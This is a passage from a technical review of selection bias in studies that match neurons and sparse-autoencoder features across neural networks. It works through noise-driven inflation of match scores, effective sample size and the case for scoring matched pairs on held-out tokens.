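The effect is large in small samples. In *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2013) drew 60 observations of 800 independent normal variables and recorded the largest absolute correlation between the first variable and any other. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the largest correlation was higher when they used 6,400 variables instead. The normal approximation puts its average at about 0.42 for 800 variables and 0.48 for 6,400. They also searched for the weighted combination of four unrelated variables that best reproduced the first variable, and its correlation with that variable could be very high. Matching each unit to a small group of units therefore inflates scores more than matching it to a single unit.

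### Example 2: many near ties just below a threshold

Suppose that a unit has 20 candidates, each with a true correlation of 0.45, and that a study counts a match when the correlation exceeds 0.5. No unit of this kind should count. The researcher has 800 independent observations, chooses the partner on one half and can score it on either half. With 400 observations the standard error is $(1-0.45^2)/20\approx0.04$, so the threshold lies about 1.25 standard errors above the true value. The chance that one particular candidate exceeds it is

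$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.50-0.45}{0.04}\right)\approx0.105$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the half that chose the partner, the unit passes if any of its 20 candidates exceeds the threshold:

$$1-(1-0.105)^{20}\approx0.89$$

About 89 per cent of such units pass in-sample and about 10 per cent pass on the held-out half. Their average scores are 0.52 in-sample and 0.45 held-out. This inflation of 0.07 raises the match rate by almost 80 percentage points because every unit's true correlation is just below the threshold. If a layer's true correlations were far from the threshold, its average score would be inflated by a similar amount but its match rate would hardly change.

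The 10 per cent that still pass do so because a single noisy score sometimes lands above the threshold, not because of circularity. A candidate that the researcher named before seeing any data would pass equally often. A count of held-out scores above the threshold is biased, even though the held-out score itself is unbiased.

The 89 per cent figure assumes independent errors, which is only approximately true here. All 20 correlations use the same unit's activations, so an unusual sample of those activations affects them all. Under normality, if the candidates have nothing in common beyond their link to the unit, their errors correlate at about 0.1 and the in-sample pass rate drops to roughly 81 per cent. If the candidates are near-duplicates that correlate at 0.9, their errors correlate at almost 0.9 and the pass rate falls to about 27 per cent, because searching 20 copies of one feature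 is little different from testing a single candidate.

Van Hasselt cites a bound that doesn't assume any particular shape for the errors. When all candidates have the same standard error, the best score overstates the best true value by at most the standard error times $\sqrt{N-1}$. For this example the bound is 0.17, more than twice the inflation under normal errors. For Example 1 it is about 6, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

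Because all 20 candidates are equally good, the researcher cannot pick a wrong one, and all the optimism comes from overstating the best correlation. If one candidate's true correlation is raised to 0.50, the search finds that candidate in only 29 per cent of samples. The in-sample score then averages 0.53 and the held-out score averages 0.46, so about half the optimism comes from overstating the best true correlation and about half from picking a worse candidate. As an estimate of the best true correlation, the held-out score is too low by slightly more than the in-sample score is too high. Van Hasselt's analysis also shows that cross-validation can have a larger bias than the plain maximum.

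### Example 3: one clear partner

Now suppose the unit has one partner with a true correlation of 0.9 and 19 rivals at 0.3, again with 400 observations. The standard errors are about 0.01 for the partner and 0.05 for each rival. The gap of 0.6 is about 13 standard errors of the difference between the two correlations, so the researcher picks the right partner in practically every sample, and the in-sample and held-out scores both average 0.90. Even with 36,864 rivals, the highest rival correlation in a sample would typically be a little under 0.5. It would average 0.9 only if the sample were as small as about 16 independent observations.

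Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, show that the coverage of confidence intervals depends on signal strength in the same way. They simulated several candidates with normal errors, picked the highest, and computed an ordinary 90 per cent interval for its true value. The interval contained the true value in less than 1 per cent of simulations when the candidates had no real differences, 78 per cent when the differences were medium, and 89 per cent when they were strong.

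Their review also shows that an overall coverage rate can hide failures. In a second simulation, one candidate had a true value of 4, all the others had 0, and the errors had a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary intervals covered the winner's true value 85 per cent of the time, but coverage was 94 per cent when the right candidate won and zero when a wrong one did. A match rate averaged over a whole layer similarly combines units with one clear partner, which contribute almost no optimism, with units that have weak or tied candidates, which contribute nearly all of it.

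Simulations by Berman and colleagues support similar advice for experiments with two treatments. The uncorrected estimate performed best when the treatments differed strongly, while choosing on one part of the data and scoring on another performed best when they were alike. Splitting the data reduces precision, and when one treatment is clearly better, there is no bias to remove.

### Mutual nearest neighbours in pure noise

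Requiring two units to choose each other seems to protect against chance matches. In fact, pure noise produces many mutual pairs. Take an $N$ by $N$ matrix of independent random numbers. An entry's row and column together contain $2N-1$ entries, each equally likely to be the largest, so the entry tops both, and marks a mutual pair, with probability $1/(2N-1)$. With $N^2$ entries, the expected number of mutual pairs is

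$$\frac{N^2}{2N-1}\approx\frac{N}{2}$$

Two networks of three units would have 1.8 mutual pairs on average, and two networks of 1,000 units would have about 500. In the larger networks, half of the units would have a mutual partner even though the two networks' units are unrelated.

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) prove this result in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* for games in which two players share one random table of payoffs. One player chooses the row and the other the column. A cell that is the best reply for both is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. The count also varies little. Its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{N/8}$, or 11 pairs for 1,000 units, according to a limit law that they report from earlier work.

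When the networks differ in size, the expected number of mutual pairs in pure noise is $N_A N_B/(N_A+N_B-1)$. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) covers this case. For networks of 3,072 and 36,864 units, the formula gives about 2,836 mutual pairs, so about 92 per cent of the units in the smaller network would have a mutual partner.

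Mutual pairs are so common because both choices use the same numbers. An entry that tops its row is already unusually high, so it has a chance of just over one half of also topping its column. Mimun and colleagues also consider players whose payoffs come from two independent tables. The two choices then agree only by coincidence, and the expected number of mutual pairs is 1, whatever the table's size. If a researcher matched the first network to the second on one set of tokens, and the second to the first on another, the count for pure noise would fall from $N/2$ to about 1.

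The mutual rule inflates the score only slightly more than choosing the best match does. On noise, a mutual pair is the largest of $2N-1$ entries, whereas a best match is the largest of $N$. In the setting of Example 1, with equally many units in both networks, the average mutual pair would score 0.14 and the average best match 0.13.

In real correlation matrices, the number of mutual pairs can be above or below $N/2$. Features that the networks really share raise it, up to $N$ if every unit has one clear counterpart. It falls when several units have the same best match. In the small matrix with units A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, A1 and A2 both correlate most with B1, but B1 can form a mutual pair with only one of them. If every unit in the first network had the same best match, there would be exactly one mutual pair, however large the networks. Units are likely to share a best match when many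 of them follow a common signal, such as a token's position in the text. So $N/2$ is not a baseline for actual studies, but the model shows that the number of mutual pairs means little without a minimum similarity, such as the one Borobia and colleagues set.

### How many observations does a corpus contain?

For text, the $n$ in all these calculations has to be the effective sample size. A unit that responds to legal language will be active on many tokens of a contract, and the next token adds little to what the last one showed. To put a number on this, let $a_k$ be the correlation between a unit's activation on one token and its activation $k$ tokens later, and let $b_k$ be the same quantity for the candidate. For two units that are unrelated to each other,

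$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)a_k b_k}$$

This is one of the existing corrections that Afyouni and colleagues review. Because the formula multiplies $a_k$ by $b_k$, dependence between tokens lowers $n_{\text{eff}}$ only when both units' activations are correlated across tokens. If the candidate's activations are independent across tokens, every $b_k$ is zero and $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$.

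In the simplest case, the dependence fades geometrically, with $a_k=a^k$ and $b_k=b^k$, and the formula for a long text becomes $n_{\text{eff}}=n(1-ab)/(1+ab)$. If neighbouring activations correlate at 0.8 in both units, 1,000 tokens carry as much information as 220 independent ones, and the expected best score in Example 1 rises from 0.13 to about 0.28.

Weak dependence can reduce the effective sample size more if it lasts. Suppose a document's topic makes each unit's activations at any two tokens correlate at 0.1, however far apart the tokens are. The denominator for a document of 1,000 tokens is then about 11, so the document is worth about 91 independent tokens. A researcher who checked only adjacent tokens would find a correlation of 0.1 and might well dismiss it.

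Afyouni and colleagues showed that ignoring dependence between brain images can produce many false positives. They correlated activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain, where no real relationship should exist. At the 5 per cent level, about 6 regions should pass by chance. When they treated the images as independent, 40 regions (35 per cent) passed. After they corrected for the dependence, 3 regions (2.6 per cent) passed.

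The formula above is valid only for unrelated units, so it suits Example 1 but not Examples 2 and 3. Afyouni and colleagues found that corrections of this type fail when the true correlation is not zero, and proposed an estimator that also uses the correlations between one series and later or earlier values of the other. The effective sample size can also be calculated from the variance of the correlation. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* defines it as one plus the reciprocal of that variance. If the correlation of two unrelated units varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.05, the effective sample size is 401, however many tokens each sample has.

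Rare firing also makes a sample less informative than its token count suggests, even when the tokens are independent. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are zero on almost every token, and tokens on which both units are silent provide little evidence about whether they respond to the same thing. Suppose a unit and 36,864 unrelated candidates each fire on 20 of a million tokens, always at a constant strength. If the unit and a candidate share $k$ of their 20 tokens, their correlation is about $k/20$. Each candidate has a chance of about $20\times20/1{,}000{,}000=0.0004$ of sharing a token with the unit, so about 15 candidates will share one by chance. The best match then scores 0.05, more than ten times the 0.004 that the normal approximation gives for a million observations. Neither the unit nor its candidates are close to normal here, so even the result that allows one variable to have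 any distribution does not apply.

The error is larger still when candidates are truly related to the unit. Suppose a candidate fires, in the long run, on 45 per cent of the tokens on which the unit fires, and fires as often as the unit overall. Their true correlation is then about 0.45. If the unit fires on only 20 of a million tokens, a researcher's estimate of that share has a standard error of 0.11. The formula $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt n$ gives 0.0008 for a million tokens, which understates the error by a factor of about 140. The formula would give 0.11 only if $n$ were about 50. Several candidates of this kind would recreate the near ties of Example 2 in a corpus that looks far too large for them. If the 20 firings came from two documents on the same subject, they could provide about as much information as two observations rather than 20. Even with scattered firings, the researcher would need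 20 million tokens to see this unit fire 400 times.

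## Which published studies choose and score matches on the same activations, and does it change their results?

At least four studies since 2023 follow the design of Li and colleagues and pair neurons across networks by correlating their activations. In all four, the researchers ran one set of texts or images through the networks, chose each neuron's partner from the resulting correlations, and computed their results from those same correlations. None of the method sections describes scoring the chosen pairs on fresh data. This probably changes most of the results very little, because the researchers had millions of tokens. It probably matters more for small sets of images, units that seldom fire, and match rates with many units close to the threshold.

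### What the researchers matched, and on what

*Rosetta Neurons*, the earliest of the four studies, used the least data. The researchers generated 1,600 images with a generative adversarial network, a model that turns random numbers into pictures, and ran them through several other vision models. They correlated every channel of the generator with every channel of each other model, over all images and positions, and kept the pairs in which each channel was among the five most correlated with the other. A generator channel counted as shared across several models only if it had a partner in every one of them. After merging channels that responded alike, the researchers typically found about 50 shared concepts, such as contours, colours and parts of objects.

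Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They averaged each neuron's best correlations in the other four models and called the neuron universal if this average exceeded the rotated baseline by more than 0.5. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied almost the same procedure to five versions of the smallest GPT-2 at three points in training. They used 5 million tokens, which they describe as relatively small, and compared each neuron with one other model at a time instead of averaging across models.

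Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured how the number of shared neurons grows with network size. They paired language models of similar size from four openly released families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5), with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and ran each pair on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. They also paired image generators with other vision models, using 50,000 generated images. They counted all pairs of neurons that were mutual nearest neighbours, with no minimum correlation. The count grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7, so larger networks shared more neurons but a smaller fraction of them.

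Studies that compare the features of sparse autoencoders use more varied designs. Some ask whether two autoencoders trained on the same network learn the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders by their weights. *SharedSAE* trained one dictionary of features for four language models and compared it with separate autoencoders that were matched afterwards. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) also trained a common dictionary, so its features need no matching.

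The table gives the design of each study. "Not stated" means that the passage describing the comparison is silent on the point.

| Study | What chose the pairs | What the result rests on | Data | Candidates per unit | Held-out scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rosetta Neurons* | Correlations | Same images | 1,600 images | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Correlations | Same tokens | 100 million tokens | 98,304 in GPT-2 medium | Not stated |
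| Nandan and colleagues | Correlations | Same tokens | 5 million tokens | 36,864 | None |
| Dravid and colleagues, language | Correlations | Number of pairs, same tokens | About 10 million tokens | 40,000 to 2 million | None, but a sweep of sample sizes |
| Dravid and colleagues, vision | Correlations | Number of pairs, same images | 50,000 images | 40,000 to 600,000 | None, but a sweep of sample sizes |
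| Ghosh and colleagues | Encoder and decoder weights | Same weights | No tokens needed to match | 16,000 or 65,000 | Does not apply |
| *SharedSAE*, matched baseline | Correlations | Correlations on aligned tokens | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kim and colleagues | No matching | Agreement on which features are active | 4,096 positions | Does not apply | Yes, from held-out documents |

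### How large the inflation is likely to be

None of the four neuron studies reports a held-out score, so the inflation has to be calculated. The formulas for the highest of many chance correlations need only the number of candidates, which is known fairly well, and the effective sample size, which is hardly known at all. The estimates below therefore use two assumptions about sample size. The optimistic one counts every token, or 100 positions per image, as independent observations. The pessimistic one counts one independent observation per 1,000 tokens (roughly one per document) or one per image.

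The two "no partner" columns give the expected best correlation for a unit whose true correlation with every candidate is zero. The last column gives the inflation, under the pessimistic assumption, for a unit with five partners that each have a true correlation of 0.5. The estimate for *Rosetta Neurons* assumes 10,000 candidates.

| Study | No partner, optimistic | No partner, pessimistic | Five tied partners, pessimistic |
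|---|---|---|---|
| *Rosetta Neurons* | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gurnee and colleagues | 0.0004 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Nandan and colleagues | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| Dravid and colleagues, largest language models | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| Dravid and colleagues, largest vision models | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

These numbers are small for the three language-model studies. A neuron needs a best correlation well over 0.5 to count as universal in GPT-2, and chance gives a neuron with no counterpart at most 0.06. The assumption of normal errors also fits these neurons fairly well, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the inputs to non-universal neurons usually have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, as in a normal distribution.

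In the same study, a neuron's best correlation depended much less on the choice of tokens than on the choice of networks. For the average neuron, the best correlation in the most similar of the four other models was 0.049 higher than in the least similar one, and for universal neurons the gap was 0.105. Even on the pessimistic assumption, sampling error would produce a gap of less than 0.01. Most of the variation therefore comes from training the network again, and more tokens would not remove it.

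The number of candidates also probably doesn't explain the growth that Dravid and colleagues report. Between their smallest and largest language models, the candidates increase about fiftyfold, but the expected highest chance correlation rises by only a fifth, from about 4.2 to 5.0 standard errors. The pair counts, too, suggest that the growth has another source. If the two networks were unrelated and their correlations independent, mutual pairs would make up half of the neurons at every size, so their number would grow with an exponent of 1. When the researchers shuffled the inputs to one network, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained and the growth disappeared.

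### Match rates close to the threshold

Inflation moves a match rate only if there are units near the threshold, and Nandan and colleagues provide the figures to estimate how many there are. They counted universal neurons at three thresholds and at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through training:

| Training steps | Margin above 0.4 | Margin above 0.5 | Margin above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
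| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Raising the threshold by 0.1 cuts the share of neurons by half or more, or by about 8 per cent of its value for every 0.01. Inflating the scores by 0.01 would therefore raise the final share at the 0.5 threshold by about 0.4 percentage points, or 160 of the 36,864 neurons. If every neuron near the threshold had five tied partners and the pessimistic sample size held, the true share would be about 5.2 per cent instead of 5.7. Most neurons probably have fewer tied partners, so the correction would be smaller.

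Inflation of half a percentage point would not change Nandan and colleagues' conclusions. They report that the share grows during training at every threshold they tried, and at each threshold it rose by roughly a fifth of its value between the first and last checkpoints. Since they used the same number of tokens and candidates at every checkpoint, inflation should raise all three shares by similar amounts and leave the trend unchanged.

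Selection alone probably does not explain the gap between the two GPT-2 studies. Gurnee and colleagues found that 4.16 per cent of neurons in the smallest GPT-2 were universal, while Nandan and colleagues, using a twentieth as many tokens, found 5.71 per cent. To produce that difference, selection would have to add about 0.04 to the scores near the threshold, more than three times the pessimistic estimate. The studies also define universality differently. A neuron with a close counterpart in one model and a weaker one in another can pass a test against the first model but fail a test that averages over four. The studies also used different versions of the Pile, and Nandan and colleagues stopped before the end of training.

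They also measured persistence, the probability that a neuron universal at one checkpoint is still universal at a later one. It was above 80 per cent overall and above 90 per cent in the last two layers. This shows that the networks change slowly, but it does not rule out sampling error. The researchers describe a single dataset of 5 million tokens, and if they used it at every checkpoint, a neuron that passed because of a quirk in those tokens would tend to pass again. Checking the scores for selection bias would require different text.

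### A small set of images

Matching and scoring on the same activations is most likely to affect the results of *Rosetta Neurons*. Each of its 1,600 images supplies many positions, but neighbouring positions often show the same object, so they aren't independent observations. If each image counts as only one observation, a channel with no counterpart would still have a best match with a correlation of about 0.1 by chance. The estimates are noisier for channels that respond to rare concepts. If a concept appears in 2 per cent of the images, its match depends on 32 of them, and the share of those images on which a candidate channel also responds has a standard error of about 0.09.

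The researchers chose the mutual rule because it "discards noisy matches", citing earlier work on matching image patches. In the pure-noise model, however, two unrelated networks of $N$ units already have about $N/2$ mutual pairs, and letting each unit name five neighbours instead of one raises the expected number to

$$N\sum_{i=0}^{4}\sum_{j=0}^{4}\binom{i+j}{i}\frac{1}{2^{\,i+j+1}}\approx 3.8\,N$$

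out of a possible $5N$. The filter is therefore weak against noise if only two models are involved. Requiring a partner in every model makes it stronger. It does not make the test independent, though, because the generator's activations on the same 1,600 images enter every comparison.

Some evidence that the pairs are useful comes from 5,000 ImageNet photographs that played no part in choosing them. The researchers searched for the generator input that would best reproduce each photograph. Adding a term that made the activations of matched channels agree raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels when they used the matches with all models. But the baseline used no pairs, so the comparison does not show how much randomly chosen pairs would have helped. It also does not measure the size of any correlation.

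### From 1,000 tokens to 100 million

Dravid and colleagues did more than the others to check whether their sample was large enough. Using Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B as a representative pair, they drew random sequences from the Pile's validation set, increasing the total from 1,000 to 100 million tokens. At each size they repeated the matching from scratch and recorded how many mutual pairs they found and how much the set overlapped with the one from the preceding size.

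The set became more stable as the number of tokens grew, and the main experiments used 10 million tokens to balance stability against compute. Matching one pair of models took eight GPUs about half an hour at the smallest scale and about 24 hours at the largest. Most of that compute scales with the size of the full correlation table, so scoring only the chosen pairs on a second set of tokens would take much less.

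The noise at each step depends on the size of the networks, and each of the two models has 524,288 neurons, 16,384 in each of 32 layers. If tokens are independent, the highest of 524,288 chance correlations averages 0.15 for 1,000 tokens, 0.005 for a million, 0.0015 for 10 million and 0.0005 for 100 million. The smallest samples are noisier than these averages, since 1,000 tokens may come from a single document. A set of pairs chosen on one document would probably change a great deal when the researchers add nine more.

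Each sample is ten times the size of the one before, so at least nine tenths of its tokens are new even if it contains the smaller sample. Comparing the two is therefore close to comparing independent samples. The smaller sample also has about ten times the error variance of the larger, so mismatches come mainly from errors in the smaller one. The overlap between the sets at 1 million and 10 million tokens mostly reflects errors at 1 million. The comparison between 10 million and 100 million is the relevant one for judging the main experiments.

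High overlap at that step would limit the bias in the match scores as well as in the choice of partners. An in-sample score is unbiased when the same candidate wins in every sample, so a pair that keeps recurring in large independent samples can have almost no upward bias. The concern is the pairs that change. The difference between two candidates' correlations has a standard error of about 0.0004 with 10 million independent tokens, and about 0.014 with an effective sample of 10,000. A neuron whose best two candidates correlate with it at 0.8 and 0.4 would keep the same partner at either sample size, but one whose best two are at 0.120 and 0.118 could easily switch at the smaller size. Among half a million candidates there must be many such near ties.

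This matters more for Dravid and colleagues than it would for a study with a threshold, because they count a mutual pair at 0.12 exactly like one at 0.9. A stable count is also weaker evidence than a stable set, because noise could remove a thousand weak pairs and create a thousand others without changing the total. They were therefore right to track the overlap as well as the count. They were also right to test a looser rule that allowed each neuron more than one neighbour. This increased the number of pairs, but the exponent stayed in a narrow range below 1.

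They ran the same sweep on images, from a single image up to 50,000, for one image generator and one vision model. By 50,000 images, the count had levelled off and the overlap between successive sets was close to 1, so at that size the number of images hardly affects which pairs the rule selects.

A further experiment varied the kind of image instead of the number, matching two vision models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, once on real photographs and once on generated ones. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set yielded about 93 per cent as many pairs as the real set. The two sets of pairs had a Jaccard index (pairs found in both divided by pairs found in either) of roughly 0.8, so about 86 per cent of the pairs from real photographs reappeared on generated images. A larger sample would not recover most of the other 14 per cent, because they depend on the source of the images.

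### Neurons that fire on few tokens

The sweep covers one pair of language models in the middle of the range, and its results may not hold at 30 billion parameters. Dravid and colleagues found that shared neurons become more specialised as models grow, responding increasingly to code and mathematics. In their sample of the Pile, about 3 per cent of tokens are mathematics and 12 per cent are code. A neuron that responds to one construction in mathematical text therefore has at most about 300,000 relevant tokens out of 10 million, and probably far fewer.

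For units of this kind, the number of firings is a better guide than the number of tokens. Suppose a candidate fires on half of the tokens on which the unit fires, and each firing is an independent observation. The table gives the number of firings in three sample sizes and, in brackets, the standard error of the estimated share:

| The unit fires on | 5 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
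|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 1,000 | 5,000 (0.007) | 10,000 (0.005) | 100,000 (0.002) |
| 1 token in 100,000 | 50 (0.07) | 100 (0.05) | 1,000 (0.02) |
| 1 token in 1,000,000 | 5 (0.22) | 10 (0.16) | 100 (0.05) |

All three samples are large enough for a unit that fires on one token in 1,000. A unit that fires on one token in a million fires only about ten times in 10 million tokens, and the best of several similar candidates can then easily score 0.2 too high. Neurons are rarely that sparse, but features in large autoencoder dictionaries often are, so a corpus that is large by the standards of neuron studies is small for them.

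Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have negative inputs and occasionally very positive ones, so they fire less often than other neurons in the same layer. These are the neurons whose match scores researchers report, and the normal approximation fails for them. Still, a neuron that responds to a particular letter or to a comma in the previous token fires thousands of times in 100 million tokens, and its partner is usually clear.

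It is still unknown whether a fixed 10 million tokens provides less evidence per neuron as the networks grow. If it does, errors in choosing pairs would increase with network size and could bend the scaling law's curve. It is hard to predict which way the curve would bend, because noise breaks some mutual pairs and creates others. Repeating the token sweep on the largest pair of models would answer the question.

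### Results that do not use the match score

Some of the findings about shared neurons avoid the problem because the researchers choose the neurons by their activations and test them on their weights and biases. Gurnee and colleagues reported that universal neurons tend to have large weights and a strongly negative input bias. Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and measured how far the neuron concentrates on a few tokens. This concentration increased with model size among the matched neurons and stayed near zero among the rest. Sampling error in the activations may put some of the wrong neurons in the matched group, which would tend to blur a difference between the groups, but it can't raise the weight measure of those neurons.

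Nandan and colleagues found that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than doing the same to non-universal neurons. Here again, the outcome is a different quantity from the correlation used to select the neurons.

An experiment on filtering code most clearly separates the data used for matching from the data used for scoring. Dravid and colleagues used text from the Pile to find a shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. They then ran it on a different dataset of functions in six programming languages and kept the functions on which it was most active. About 98 per cent of the selected functions were JavaScript, compared with 9 per cent for a JavaScript neuron without a match and 6 per cent for a random sample. Selection on the Pile cannot inflate a result on the second dataset. However, the experiment compares only one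 neuron of each kind, so it does not show that shared neurons are generally this selective.

### Features matched by their weights

Studies of whether autoencoder features reproduce usually compare weights, which involves no evaluation tokens. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on 5 million to 500 million activations from three language models, keeping the number of training steps fixed. They matched the features of each smaller run to those of the 500-million-activation run with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They ran the matching separately on the encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires, and on the decoder weights.

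For one type of autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, 2 per cent of features had a strict match after 5 million activations and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction was nearly as good with far fewer activations as with 500 million, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that retraining would produce the same features.

Choosing the best of 16,000 candidates still favours high similarities, even when the weights are exact. But for random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, the best of 16,000 cosine similarities would average only about 0.08. A researcher can also partly check for this bias by choosing a partner by its encoder weights and scoring it by its decoder weights. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, agreement between matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights is a weak criterion by itself. Both can pair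 the same two features even when those features are only moderately similar.

They varied the amount of training data, not the random seed. On the effect of the seed, they cite Paulo and Belrose, who also used Hungarian matching and found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different seeds learn substantially different features. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change with the seed carry little of the information needed for reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur across seeds. On that reading, the two autoencoders describe the same subspace with different axes.

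Selection bias cannot explain a low match rate, just as it cannot explain the unmatched units of Li and colleagues. It is harder to judge whether 29 per cent is a poor result or close to the best possible. That depends on how well two autoencoders trained on the full 500 million activations with different seeds would match each other.

### Shared dictionaries and chosen examples

*SharedSAE* found that features of its shared dictionary had correlations 1.8 times as high as features of separate autoencoders. A shared feature has the same index in all four models, so it needs no matching, whereas *SharedSAE* had to pair the separate autoencoders' features by best correlation. If it matched and scored those features on the same tokens, the baseline is too high and the true ratio is larger than 1.8, so circularity would make the paper understate its own result.

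The same comparison has a related problem. During training, the four models can choose the active features jointly, by adding up their votes. If they also do so during evaluation, the features are active together by construction, which accounts for part of the measured correlation. With joint selection, SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, had higher correlations than the new dictionary. When each model chose its features alone, the new dictionary had the higher correlations. The paper's claim is based on the second comparison, which is the sound one.

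Kim and colleagues split their corpus by document and measured agreement on documents they had kept out of training. For each of 4,096 held-out positions, they listed the 32 most active features in each of two models and computed the Jaccard index of the two lists. The average index was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair of models, so about 24 of the 32 features were the same.

They also show two features, one for cardinal numbers and one for nationalities, with Jaccard indices of 0.85 and 0.82. These indices are for individual features, while the average of about 0.6 compares whole lists of active features, so they are not directly comparable. Examples that researchers pick from a dictionary of 32,768 features can show what a shared feature looks like, but not how well the typical feature agrees, so the held-out average is a better figure to quote.

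Kim and colleagues also selected models before training. They tested which language models could be aligned with a reference model and kept those that identified the matching text among 4,096 candidates more than half of the time. Every model scored either at least 90 per cent or at most 5 per cent, so noise is very unlikely to have decided which models passed. Because the remaining models had already passed a test of agreement, the high agreement among them applies only to compatible models, as the researchers say, and some language models are not compatible.

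## How does a held-out token set correct the match rate?

A researcher can correct the match rate by setting aside part of the text before matching any units and using it only to score the pairs. The four neuron studies lack this correction, but *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) assigns partners on training responses and averages the correlations of those pairs over test responses.

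### One half to match, one half to score

The procedure takes five steps:

1. Collect documents that played no part in training any autoencoder under comparison, remove duplicates, and assign each remaining document at random to a matching half or a scoring half.
2. Fix the layer, the matching rule and the threshold.
3. Run both networks on the matching half, compute the full correlation matrix, and record each unit's partner and in-sample score.
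4. Run both networks on the scoring half and compute one correlation for each recorded pair, which is its held-out score.
5. Report the match rate as the share of units whose held-out score exceeds the threshold.

Each neuron keeps the partner recorded on the matching half, even if another candidate has a higher correlation on the scoring half, because switching would turn the scoring half into a second matching half. For two networks with 36,864 neurons each, matching takes about 1.36 billion correlations and scoring adds only 36,864, though the researcher still has to run both networks on the additional text.

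In the near-tie example, with 20 candidates at 0.45 and a threshold of 0.5, the split removes all of the error in the average score but only some of the error in the match rate. The match rate is still off by 10 percentage points because the split removes the error from choosing among the candidates but not the error from noise in a single measurement.

### What the held-out score estimates

The held-out score estimates the recorded pair's true correlation without bias, and Neufeld and colleagues prove a corresponding result for confidence intervals. If the two halves are independent, an ordinary 90 per cent interval computed on the scoring half covers the selected quantity's true value 90 per cent of the time, whichever candidate the researcher chose using the matching half. For a pair that scores 0.45 on 400 independent observations, the interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.52. The researcher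 doesn't need a formal rule for choosing partners, and can inspect the matching half by eye and discard odd-looking units as long as nobody looks at the scoring half.

The in-sample score tends to overestimate the best correlation available in the other network, and the held-out score tends to underestimate it. Under the conditions that van Hasselt gives, twenty equally good candidates with independent errors are the worst case for the in-sample score, but they don't bias the held-out score. With ties, the in-sample score would be unbiased only if the tied candidates always scored identically, as exact copies of one unit do.

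He also explains why no formula can remove the bias in general. If one candidate's true correlation rises while another's stays at 0.45, the highest true value stays at 0.45 until the rising candidate passes it, then climbs with that candidate, so its graph has a corner. The average result of any reasonable estimator changes smoothly, so its graph cannot have this corner. This rules out an estimator that is unbiased for every possible set of true values, but one can still be unbiased for a particular set.

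In Van Hasselt's simulations of internet advertising, the accuracy of the highest observed click rate depended heavily on the setting. When 100,000 visitors were divided among 1,000 advertisements that all had a true click rate of 50 per cent, the highest observed rate was more than 15 percentage points too high. He then spread the true rates between 2 and 5 per cent and used 300,000 visitors. With 30 advertisements, the uncorrected highest rate was the most accurate estimate he tried, but with 3,000 it was the least accurate. He advises computing both the uncorrected and the held-out estimate, and trusting them more when they are close together. The true maximum will often lie between them, but he warns against simply averaging the two, because nearly all the error may be in one of them.

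### Units close to the threshold

Noise in the held-out score moves units across the threshold in both directions. If unit $i$'s recorded pair has true correlation $\rho_i$ and its held-out score has standard error $s_i$, the expected held-out match rate over $N$ units with threshold $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho_i-c}{s_i}\right)$$

Suppose that 100 units have a true correlation of 0.55 with their pairs and 900 have one of 0.45, and that the researcher scores them on 400 independent observations. By chance, about 8 of the 100 true matches fall below the 0.5 threshold and about 94 of the other units rise above it, so the researcher counts about 187 matches instead of 100. If 900 units are at 0.55 and 100 at 0.45, the count is about 842 instead of 900. The held-out rate is too high when more units have true correlations just below the threshold than just above it,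 and too low in the opposite case.

Real networks probably resemble the first case at the thresholds researchers use. In Nandan and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 models, the share of universal neurons fell by half or more each time the threshold rose by 0.1. If true correlations become rarer at that rate and every score has a standard error of 0.04, the held-out match rate is too high by about 5 per cent of its value. The excess is about 35 per cent at a standard error of 0.1 and less than 1 per cent at 0.01. Only a larger scoring set reduces this error. Reporting the rate at several thresholds, or showing the full distribution of held-out scores, lets readers judge how many units are at risk of misclassification.

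### Do both halves choose the same partner?

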